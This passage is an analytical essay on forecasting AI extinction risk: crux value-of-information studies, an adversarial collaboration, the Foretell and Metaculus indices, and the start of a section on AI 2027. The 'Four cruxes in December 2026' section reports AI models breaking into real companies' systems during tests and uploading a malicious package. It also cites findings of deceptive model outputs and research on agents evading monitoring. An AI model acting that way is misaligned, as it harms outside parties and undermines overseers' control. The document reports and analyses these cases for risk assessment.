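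Here P(U|c) is the probability of extinction if the crux happens. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a new probability p and an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the forecast doesn't change, and it grows as p moves away from q.

The raw number is hard to interpret, and it can never be large for someone who is already nearly certain. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the most that anyone could learn, which is the value of being told for certain whether extinction will happen:

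maximum VOI = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The result is the *percentage of maximum value of information*, the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1%, so her maximum is 0.0560. She considers two hypothetical cruxes, a fairly likely warning sign and a dramatic event that would raise her forecast to 50%.

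| | Warning sign | Dramatic event |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 0.01% |
| Risk of extinction if it does | 3% | 50% |
| Risk of extinction if it doesn't | 0.5% | 0.995% |
| Value of information | 0.00387 | 0.00016 |
| Percentage of maximum | 6.9% | 0.3% |

The warning sign scores 24 times as high, even though the dramatic event would change her forecast far more if it happened. It will almost certainly not happen, and she would learn almost nothing from its absence.

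A crux can also score zero, even if the event would do great harm. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a page of data and code, a forecaster gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Her probability of an AI catastrophe is 3% whether or not this happens, so the attack has no value as evidence of what AI will do by 2100.

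### What the superforecasters found informative

Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions due between 2040 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be chance (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than every platform question.

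| Question | Origin | Due | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% |
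| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Platforms | 2027 | 0.28% |
| AI passes a Turing test set out in a public bet | Platforms | 2030 | 0.27% |

One person's answers account for most of the 3.55%. This forecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut people out on such a scale, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if they did. These answers score 25% of the maximum. The event is very unlikely, like the dramatic event in the table above, but the cases where it happens account for half of this person's total risk (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, of the 0.1%), compared with only half a percent in the invented example.

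The other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5% on the same question. By a rough calculation from the published averages, leaving out the unusual answer would cut the interview questions' overall lead from about nine times to about six. The top score of 6.34% also depends heavily on one person. McCaslin and colleagues defend keeping such answers because an odd opinion in a group of eight may represent a real minority of forecasters. That is reasonable, but it means a second group of eight could easily produce a different ranking. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between any two individual questions.

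The comparison also wasn't quite even. Most of the interview questions had already passed a round designed to find informative ones, while the researchers chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. People often forecast on a platform because they care about an event for its own sake. The result is decent evidence that looking for informative questions works better than taking the most popular ones, but weaker evidence that interviews are the best way to look, especially as the process took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers.

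### How far platforms lean toward capabilities

McCaslin and colleagues also labeled all 75 interview questions and 265 platform questions by topic. Many questions had more than one topic, so the table shows each topic's share of all labels.

| Topic | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (AI capabilities and investment) | 36% | 48% |
| Social, political and economic | 24% | 33% |
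| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

Nearly three-quarters of the platform questions were at least partly about acceleration, while only about one in ten was about harms. Someone who relied on the platforms would therefore get many forecasts of AI capabilities but few of whether people can control AI or whether it is already doing damage. The gap partly reflects who was interviewed, since 13 of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10%. But even on alignment, a researcher who compared 31 of the experts' ideas with the existing questions judged that 17 were mostly or entirely missing from the platforms.

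Capability questions were of some use to a group of eleven worried experts, who also rated some of the questions. Four to six of them answered each one. A popular platform question about whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 scored 4.19% among these experts, compared with 0.14% among the superforecasters. Only four experts answered it, but the result is a reason not to dismiss capability forecasts based on the superforecasters' ratings alone.

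### Informative about what?

These scores measure how much forecasters expect to change their minds, but not whether the change would make their forecasts more accurate. A question would have a high value of information if forecasters believed its answer was strong evidence about the risk of extinction, even if they were wrong.

Conditional forecasts about distant events are also hard to make. Many forecasters at first gave answers that couldn't all be true. For example, if a crux has a 10% chance of happening and would raise the risk of extinction to 5%, the total risk must be at least 0.5%, so a forecaster can't also put it at 0.25%. In the survey, forecasters were asked to correct such mistakes, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Researchers have very little evidence on how accurate conditional forecasts are.

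Forecasters may disagree about whether an event would be good or bad news, or in Bostrom's terms, about its sign. One question was whether there would still be no "aligned AGI" by 2070, meaning an AI with broad human-level abilities that passes alignment tests and that experts believe is aligned. It was the worried experts' most informative question, at 14.71%. A "yes" would have multiplied their estimate of the risk by 1.5 on average, but the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as evidence that nobody had built AGI at all.

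Warning events have the same problem. The experts would have nearly doubled their estimate of the risk if AI systems had shut many people out of banking, voting or travel by 2030. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's other study, which included many of the same people, the worried group expected to become less worried after a series of increasingly destructive AI incidents, mainly because governments would react. The institute suggests in comments on its summary that people might respond less forcefully to lost access than to deaths, but warns that the groups were very small.

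The experts also found distant questions much more informative than near-term ones. Their average score was 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070, but 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). For this group, at least, most of the useful feedback would arrive too late to help with decisions in the next few years.

Several cruxes together could matter more than any one of them. Seven of the superforecasters, whose estimates of the risk initially averaged 0.94%, considered all 16 combinations of four risk-raising events. If all four happened, their average would rise 10.7-fold, to about 10%. If none happened, it would fall to about 0.3%. But two of the events weren't due until 2050, so the full result would take decades.

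### Two months of organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on a project from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, who saw much less risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The researchers asked the two groups to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. This was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

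The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried group spent a median of 31. Pairs from opposite sides talked by video every two weeks and summarised each other's views. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising and about an hour on each of four.

The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. The project began just after the release of GPT-4, and three of the six said they lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were responding more to AI risk. Some of the small convergence therefore came from the news rather than from the discussion.

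The strict definition of existential catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, doesn't explain the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group's median forecast was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would be the kind of real demonstration of danger the sceptics wanted to see. Without one, the worried group would be somewhat reassured, because AI would have progressed for several more years without showing those abilities.

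Otherwise, the two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The worried group's tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI, two of the most common topics in public debate, were weak cruxes for both. Each group also found it very informative whether its own peers would change their minds. That is sensible if the peers have noticed new evidence, but if everyone waits for everyone else, a group's forecast could stay the same for years despite important news.

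### Why the gap barely closed

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the METR crux would, in expectation, narrow the disagreement between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because that chance alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%. So no event that a typical sceptic considers likely could make them very worried.

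It also matters whether the two sides disagree about the crux itself. Suppose a worried forecaster is at 20% and gives a crux a 50% chance. She would go to 30% if it happened and to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.1% gives it a 10% chance and would go to 0.55% or 0.05%. McCaslin and colleagues find a compromise between two such probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the compromise is 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is then

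(0.25 × 29.45) + (0.75 × 9.95) = 14.8 percentage points

which is about a quarter less than the original 19.9. But if both forecasters had given the crux the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at 19.9, because neither forecaster can expect their own forecast to drift. A crux can be expected to narrow a gap like this one only if the two sides make different predictions about the crux.

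Much of the disagreement in this study was about what would happen later. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of very bad outcomes from AI in that period, such as extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%.

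Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains much of this, since both sides could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics generally expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested another explanation, that anyone predicting a break with history has to argue for it, while a sceptic can point to the lack of precedent. That could account for some of the difference in style, but it doesn't show which side is right.

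Better discussion might still help, but other evidence suggests that full agreement is unlikely. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map arguments about AI from a popular podcast, and found that the disagreements were mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals. If so, evidence could settle many of them in principle, though much of it may not arrive by 2030.

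### Four cruxes in December 2026

Some of the most relevant recent evidence comes from security tests in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The company disclosed four such cases between 30 July and 9 September 2026. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It considered this behaviour misaligned, but found no attempt to conceal it in the four cases.

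Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

**Deceptive behaviour.** The interview question on deception can resolve as true in three ways:

- An unintended action by a leading developer's AI triggers an inquiry, which finds that the AI deceived, or may have deceived, its developers or users.
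- An unintended action does at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that the AI was hiding its plan.
- A leading developer publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively.

Anthropic's four incidents led to an inquiry that found no concealment, so they don't meet the first test and don't appear to meet the second.

The third test is much easier to pass, and developers seem to have passed it long before these incidents. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reported that a monitoring system had flagged about 0.8% of the responses it checked from the company's o1-preview model as deceptive. On a literal reading of the question, that resolves it as true. The superforecasters had given this a 32% chance and the experts 66%. On average, the superforecasters expected a "yes" to roughly triple their estimate of extinction risk, but a few flagged chatbot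 answers would be a strange reason to do that. The expert who suggested the question had imagined a deployed AI doing something harmful, followed by an investigation that ruled out a mistake, but the written criteria allow much weaker evidence.

**Copying itself and avoiding shutdown.** The METR crux is a stricter test, and the disclosed incidents don't meet it. Breaking into a computer might help an AI acquire resources or copy itself, but that isn't evidence that it can do both and also avoid being shut down. In October 2026, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported several ways an AI agent could avoid OpenAI's monitoring, but such an agent might still be easy to turn off once someone notices it. The incidents do make the crux look more plausible, because they involved real systems, which is the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted.

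**Shutting people out.** The security incidents also fall well short of what would resolve the highest-scoring 2030 question as true. A company losing control of a test is bad, but for the question to resolve as true, AI systems would have to do something like keep 1% of a country's people from much of their money for a year, or stop 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

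This question could also resolve as true because of fairly ordinary bank fraud detection. An example given with the question is that UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts over suspected financial crime in 2019/2020. If an AI fraud detector made that many decisions and the accounts stayed frozen for a year, it could affect around 1% of the population, depending on how many accounts each person had. The original suggestion also required significant harm and an inadequate response, but the written criteria left those out.

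**Purchases made by AI.** Another question resolves as true if, by 2030, at least a million people use AI products designed to make complex and unfamiliar purchases on their own. It can also resolve based on AI's share of companies' purchasing. This may be close to happening. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts that users connect. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's competing agent, by October. A general assistant that can also shop may not count as "designed" for complex purchases, so the answer could depend on how that word is interpreted.

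The superforecasters gave the event a 35% chance and the experts 54%. The superforecasters expected that, if it happened, their estimate of the risk would barely change, while the experts expected theirs to rise to about 1.6 times its earlier level. The event is therefore a good early test of whether the experts would react as they predicted.

### Whether anyone has changed their mind as predicted

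Forecasts made since 2023 can't show this yet. The AI safety leaders answered their survey in February 2026, and the institute's expert panel gave its latest estimates of catastrophe in May and June, both before Anthropic's first disclosure on 30 July. They also involved different people and slightly different questions from the 2023 forecasts, so a comparison would be weak evidence of whether anyone had reacted to a particular crux.

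Two of the original superforecasters raised their estimates between July 2023 and early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in between, or the exercise of thinking through the 16 combinations, may have caused the increases. These fourfold increases are larger than the average change that the superforecasters predicted for any 2030 crux except AI shutting people out. If thinking about a question for longer can change a forecast this much, it will be hard to tell whether the crux caused a later change.

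McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the same people again once the 2030 questions resolve. The institute could start earlier with any question that resolves sooner. It could also ask a similar group that hasn't been told the result, to see how much forecasts change for other reasons. If the forecasts change as predicted, that would show that the forecasters understood their own reasoning, though they could still be wrong about extinction. For example, the experts' average forecast of extinction risk is 17%, and their conditional forecasts imply that it should rise to about 27% if autonomous purchasing happens. If they still say 17% after it happens, and no good news has offset it, their conditional forecasts were poor predictions of how their own beliefs would change.

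## Combining short-term forecasts into an index: Foretell and Metaculus

A single crux usually changes a long-run forecast only a little, so a forecaster may want to watch many near-term questions and combine the answers. An *index* is a weighted sum of several measurements or forecasts. Economists use long-term records to set the weights in a surrogate index, but AI has no such records, so anyone who builds an index about AI has to choose the weights.

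### Splitting 2025 into things a crowd can forecast

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, launched a forecasting platform called Foretell in 2020. By October it had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students in relevant fields. In *Future Indices*, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) used Foretell to ask what technology and national security would look like in 2025.

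That question is too broad to resolve. Philip Tetlock had suggested replacing such questions with clusters of narrower, shorter-term ones whose outcomes together make one answer to the broad question more plausible than another. Foretell used a simplified version of his idea.

Page and colleagues began with two uncertainties: whether tensions between the United States and China would rise or fall, and whether the US AI industry would boom or decline. They wrote three scenarios:

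- *Tense Economic-Security Balance*: tensions rise and the AI industry booms. Economic and security goals keep conflicting, and there are deep divisions between the Department of Defense and the AI industry.
- *Virtually Integrated*: tensions fall and the AI industry booms, with help from public interest in automation and a remote, global workforce.
- *Domestic & Securitized*: tensions rise and the economy deteriorates. It becomes less global, and AI companies depend more on defence money.

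They left out the fourth combination, falling tensions and a declining industry, because they judged it unlikely after consulting experts.

Next they listed the trends, or predictors, that would come before each scenario, and found one or more metrics for each predictor. Rising US–China tension had four metrics: trade between the two countries, US visas for Chinese citizens with extraordinary abilities, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.

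The crowd saw each metric's history and forecast its future values. Page and colleagues then compared the crowd's forecast with a statistical projection of the historical trend:

trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

For 2021, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing this difference by the width of the projection's interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of about −0.9. The projection lies in the middle of its interval, so any departure beyond 0.5 in either direction is outside the range we would expect from the trend alone.

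Falling trade counts as rising tension, so this metric added 0.9 to the tension score. The other three added 1.1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.6. Page and colleagues note that the average would be 0.8 if trade had half the weight and airspace incursions a tenth.

The table shows the departure for each predictor and the direction each scenario would lead us to expect.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
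|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China tensions | +0.6 | Up | Down | Up |
| Defence Department investment in AI research | +0.2 | Up | Down | Up |
| Commercial investment in AI research | +0.2 | Down | Up | Up |
| Migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | Down | Up | Not a predictor |
| Remote work in technology | +5.2 | Stable or down | Up | Not a predictor |

Page and colleagues judged that the forecasts supported the Domestic & Securitized and Tense Economic-Security Balance scenarios almost equally, because the crowd expected both tensions and defence investment to exceed their trends. The commercial investment forecast slightly favoured Tense Economic-Security Balance. But both investment forecasts departed only slightly from trend, and when CSET later tested the method, it treated any departure below 0.3 as no departure.

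### How one metric could have decided the result

Page and colleagues did not calculate a total for each scenario. They thought that with so few metrics, another round of weighting would magnify errors without adding insight.

Their own figures suggest they were right. Suppose an analyst had weighted every predictor equally and scored each scenario by adding the departures in the direction it implied and subtracting those in the opposite direction. Virtually Integrated, which Page and colleagues had almost ruled out, would have come first with 0.86, ahead of Tense Economic-Security Balance at 0.33 and Domestic & Securitized at −0.86.

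Nearly all of that lead comes from remote work, which had surged during the COVID-19 pandemic. Without it, Tense Economic-Security Balance would have scored 0.33, Domestic & Securitized 0.23 and Virtually Integrated −0.23. If the analyst had kept remote work but capped each predictor's departure at 1, Tense Economic-Security Balance would have led Virtually Integrated by 0.33 to 0.02. Each of these rules is defensible, and the choice between them affects the result more than any of the crowd's forecasts about China.

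### Sixteen metrics, and then the real 2025

CSET checked the crowd's accuracy after 16 metrics had resolved. For US–China trade in 2020, the crowd forecast $510 billion, the projection was $635 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd missed by about 0.3 of the confidence interval and the projection by 0.5. Across all 16 metrics, the crowd's average error was 0.34, compared with about 0.55 for the projection. The crowd did better on eight metrics, the projection did better on three, and the other five were effectively ties.

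This result is encouraging, given that the median forecast in the existential risk tournament was no better than extending the trend, but the sample is small. Some questions also stayed open during the period they covered, so forecasters could have seen part of the answer. CSET rechecked the most doubtful cases using earlier forecasts and found no material difference.

The test shows that the crowd could forecast the metrics, but not that the metrics pointed to the right scenario. In one of its worst mistakes, the crowd expected the Defense Department's spending on AI contracts and grants to be well above the trend, but it was below. This mistake affected the choice of scenario, because higher defence investment had been one of the two reasons for preferring the leading scenarios to Virtually Integrated.

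The real 2025 came closest to Tense Economic-Security Balance. The United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100% in April before agreeing to a truce, while investment in AI boomed. Economic and security goals also conflicted, such as when the US government stopped Nvidia from selling one of its AI chips to China in the spring, then reversed the decision in the summer. The scenario's deep divisions between the military and the AI industry are harder to find. In July the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

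Page and colleagues had the right scenario on their shortlist, but this is only weak evidence for the method. A random choice of two of the three scenarios would have included the right one two times in three. Someone who simply assumed in 2020 that tensions and the AI industry would both keep growing would have picked that exact scenario. Commercial investment, the predictor that separated the two leading scenarios, pointed to the right one, but by an amount that CSET would later have rounded to zero.

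Foretell left Georgetown in 2022 and became INFER, based at the University of Maryland. The research organisation RAND later took it over as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The initiative still splits up big questions. According to *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025), it divides a broad question into drivers, then sub-drivers, then forecasting questions that it calls signals. Hickman, who had also worked on the conditional trees study, wanted to combine the forecasts on these signals into a single number on Metaculus.

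### Three questions for an oracle

The first topic was whether the world would be ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2030. Metaculus held a workshop on it in November 2024 at The Curve, an AI conference. In *The Curve*, Metaculus gave participants a starting set of questions on governance, energy demand and social resilience, and asked them for better ones.

Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and choose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. This is a clever prompt because it discourages questions that participants could already answer, and pairs of questions whose answers would always match. Participants then defended their choices, criticised one another's and distributed ten points each. This process produced eight questions.

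Two tied for the most points. One was about legislation that would require AI companies to follow their own safety policies, submit to outside audits and be transparent. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

The *AGI 2030 Readiness Index* combines forecasts on the eight questions into a number from −100 to 100. Each question has a weight and a direction, which determines whether a "yes" raises or lowers the index. For yes/no questions, a formula that fits Hickman's description is:

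index = 100 × Σ wᵢ dᵢ (2pᵢ − 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability of a "yes" to question i, and wᵢ is the question's weight. The weights add up to 1. The direction dᵢ is 1 if a "yes" is good and −1 if it is bad. A question scores 100 if the good answer is certain, 0 if the chances are even and −100 if the bad answer is certain. Today's index is therefore a forecast of its value once every question has resolved.

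The chart in Hickman's announcement used invented data to show what an index would look like, so it isn't a reading. Real forecasts are available for these questions, four from the index and a fifth, on alignment techniques, that is probably also part of it:

| Question | Better answer | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US government keep a public list of AI safety incidents at the start of 2030? | Yes | 50% (October 2025) | 0 |
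| Will every frontier AI lab be collaborating with another on safety research at the start of 2030? | Yes | 11% (June 2026) | −78 |
| Will any frontier model come out in 2029 without an outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities? | No | 75% (June 2026) | −50 |
| Will there be a global mechanism for distributing the benefits of AI before 2030? | Yes | 0.5% (October 2025) | −99 |
| What share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment techniques sufficient? | Higher | 19.8% (June 2026) | Depends on the scale |

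The forecast on outside evaluations has worsened. In October 2025, sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025) showed a 60% chance of such a release. By June 2026, the related forecasts shown with Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* gave a 75% chance. The question's score therefore fell from −20 to −50. If all eight questions had equal weight, this change alone would lower the index by almost four points.

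The median forecast about alignment techniques on Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) rose from 23.6% in January 2025 to 29.8% in March and 40.6% in September, then fell to 19.8% by June 2026. Only 14 people had answered by January 2025 and 25 by March, so new forecasters could explain much of the early rise. The later fall is bad news if it reflects what forecasters learned about alignment. The question asks for a share of experts instead of a probability, so whoever builds the index has to decide what share counts as neutral.

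Half the experts would be a natural choice, but a reader who thinks a dangerous technology needs near-unanimous approval might choose 90%.

### What the level leaves out

The level of the index depends heavily on how ambitious the questions are, so an index below zero does not necessarily mean "unready". For example, the forecast for the US incident list comes from Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents related to* (2025). Changing "the US government" to "any government" would make a "yes" more likely and raise the index, although the world would be no readier.

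The benefits question is the most extreme example of this problem. Metaculus gave the 0.5% forecast alongside a similar question that had already failed, AABoyles' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), about whether a company would promise to share exceptionally large profits. Because the probability is so low, forecasters would learn almost nothing by asking the oracle about a global mechanism. Yet if the eight questions had equal weight, this one would keep the index about 12 points lower until 2030.

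Changes in the index are more informative than its level, provided the questions stay the same. As with a single forecast, a fall means the news was worse than expected. The size of a change also depends on the number of questions. In an index of eight equally weighted questions, a question whose forecast rises from 0% to 100% adds 25 points. In July 2026 Metaculus also listed an index of threats to US democracy with 40 questions, where the same change would move the index by only five points.

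The questions can also miss real progress. METR describes a California law, SB 53, that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to a state office. Developers can be fined up to $1 million each time they break their framework. The law covers part of what the two top-weighted questions are about, but the incident question wouldn't resolve as "yes" because a state office that receives reports isn't a US government list. The law may also do less than it appears to, because a company can weaken its framework before it becomes hard to comply with.

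The workshop participants also assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030, while Metaculus asks what will be true at the start of 2030 whether or not AGI is close. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives that year. If it is about to arrive, officials are worried and have an 80% chance of keeping an incident list. Otherwise, the chance is 40%. The overall probability is (0.25 × 80%) + (0.75 × 40%) = 50%. The index uses this 50%, but the probability under the workshop's assumption is 80%.

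The assumption about 2030 is at least reasonable. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030. But half of the probability was on earlier dates, and an incident list that starts in 2029 wouldn't help anyone prepare if AGI arrived in 2028.

### Two safeguards that never work together

Averaging causes a deeper problem when safeguards depend on each other. Suppose people can keep control of advanced AI only if auditors can detect sabotage and a regulator can shut down the system responsible. Each safeguard has a 50% chance of being ready in 2030. An index of the two reads 0 in all of the following cases:

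| How the safeguards are related | Chance that both are ready | Chance that at least one is ready | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| They are independent | 25% | 75% | 0 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0% | 100% | 0 |

If both safeguards are necessary, the world's chance of being protected could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. It could easily be 0 if the two compete for the same small group of experts or the same budget. In that case, the index will still be 0 once both questions resolve, and people will certainly have lost control.

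If either safeguard alone would be enough, the order reverses, and the third case is best. An analyst who knows only the two probabilities can't tell which situation the world is in.

Changing the weights doesn't help, because any weighted average of 0 and 0 is 0. A geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities and takes a root, wouldn't help either, because the geometric mean of 50% and 50% is 50% in every row. Metaculus would have to ask a separate question about whether both safeguards will be ready. Eight questions make 28 pairs, which is too many to ask about, but the participants could pick the few in which one safeguard is useless without the other.

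The average could also mislead someone who used it to choose a policy. Suppose the two safeguards are independent, and that auditing has a 90% chance of being ready and shutdown a 10% chance. The chance that both are ready is 9%. Raising auditing to 100% would increase this to 10%, while raising shutdown to 20% would increase it to 18%. Both policies would raise the average by the same amount, so an official who wanted to raise the average would have no reason to prefer the second policy, which increases the chance that both safeguards are ready by nine times as much.

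### Who sets the weights

The workshop participants chose the weights for the readiness index, and people who attend a conference about AI may define readiness differently from other people. Hickman reports that the participants also disagreed among themselves about how likely the answers were, how closely they were correlated and what counted as being ready.

Adding up points conceals this kind of disagreement. If ten participants each give two points to one question, it gets 20 points. Another question also gets 20 if two participants give it all their points and the other eight give it none. The two questions have the same weight, although only the first has broad support.

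The choice of weights can change the index a lot. With the forecasts in the table above, someone who cares equally about the incident list and outside evaluations, and about nothing else, would put readiness at −25. Someone who cares only about collaboration between labs and sharing the benefits, and equally about each, would put it at about −89, even if the two people agreed on every probability. Metaculus could show how much the weights matter by publishing the index under each participant's own ten points, next to the combined version.

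Testing whether the weights are right is much harder, since nobody can observe readiness. Hickman allows index authors to set the weights with a measure such as value of information, which McCaslin and colleagues used to rank cruxes, or to make them completely "vibes-based". Using value of information is more disciplined, but it would give a tiny weight to an essential safeguard that is almost certain to be missing, because forecasters already expect it to be missing. The weight would be tiny even if the safeguard's absence meant that the world wasn't ready at all.

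Researchers could at least test whether the weights reflect what the people who set them believe. They could describe two worlds in 2030, one with an incident list but no outside evaluations and the other the reverse, and ask participants which is readier for AGI. After enough comparisons, they could calculate the weights that best fit the answers and compare them with the points. If participants valued two safeguards together at much more than the sum of their separate values, no weighted average would fit. Repeating the exercise with a different group could show whether the result depended on who attended the workshop.

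None of that would show that the participants' beliefs are true. To test them, researchers would need to compare many index readings with some later outcome, such as how quickly governments respond to the next serious AI incident. Foretell provides one such comparison after five years. CSET could have learned more by writing dozens of sets of scenarios on different topics in 2020, fixing the weights in advance, and checking how often the highest-scoring scenario came closest to what happened.

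People who want a particular policy may also try to influence the index. Page and colleagues warn that their method depends on forecasters acting in good faith. Forecasters who exaggerate damage their own record when the questions resolve. An advocate could influence the index more, and with less risk, through the choice of weights, because a bad choice doesn't damage anyone's record.

### An index as a way to organise disagreement

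Hickman would probably accept much of this criticism, since the announcement invites readers to object to the weights: "It would be a sorry index that received no push-back." Hickman hopes an index will give people a place to discuss where the world is heading and how they would know. On this view, the index succeeds if someone notices that a vital safeguard is missing from the list and can say how much weight it deserves.

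This defends the list of questions well, but the total less so. Two people can argue productively about whether an incident list matters more than outside evaluations without calculating that the world is at −40. Metaculus had already run such a discussion without a total in 2023, in a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Aldred (2023) reports in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop* that forecasters and subject experts compared policies for reducing AI risk. They were most hopeful about export controls on models and about restricting outside access to models to prevent its use in setting off recursive self-improvement, though they noted that export controls might hamper open-source developers. Because these judgments are separate, readers who disagree can tell which one they dispute.

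The total is still useful because people notice when it moves. Page and colleagues wanted Foretell to work partly as a warning system. Two officials might disagree about whether the world was heading for the Domestic & Securitized scenario, but agree on what to do if it was. By tracking dozens of metrics, they could find out sooner that they needed to act. A large fall in an index could prompt them to check its components for the cause, which the index alone wouldn't show.

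CSET came closer to organising a disagreement in a second Foretell study, about whether relations between the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would improve. It interviewed and surveyed 17 people with expertise or a role in policy, then divided them into those who expected relations to improve over five years and those who expected them to stay the same or get worse. Both groups and a crowd of nearly 400 people forecast the same metrics.

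The optimists expected higher revenue and larger defence contracts for the big technology companies, and more public confidence in the military. The crowd sided with the pessimists on all three. CSET suggests using a crowd this way, as a reliable third party that can settle a dispute about facts. An optimist who trusted the crowd would have a specific reason to be less hopeful.

Nearly half of the optimists, but none of the pessimists, thought a stronger US technology sector would improve relations with the Defense Department. Anyone who built an index of the relationship would therefore have to decide whether rising technology revenue should raise it, lower it or be left out, and a crowd can't settle that by forecasting the revenue. The fairest solution would be to publish one index for each view, so that readers could see when the same news made one side more hopeful but not the other.

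## Checking the world against a written scenario: AI 2027

Foretell's researchers compared a set of metrics with three short scenarios. A longer scenario with dates gives people far more to check, such as how far through the story the world is and which of the story's possible endings looks closer.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a story of this kind about OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and scrapped the draft and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it in April 2025, they thought artificial general intelligence was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

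### One vote, two endings

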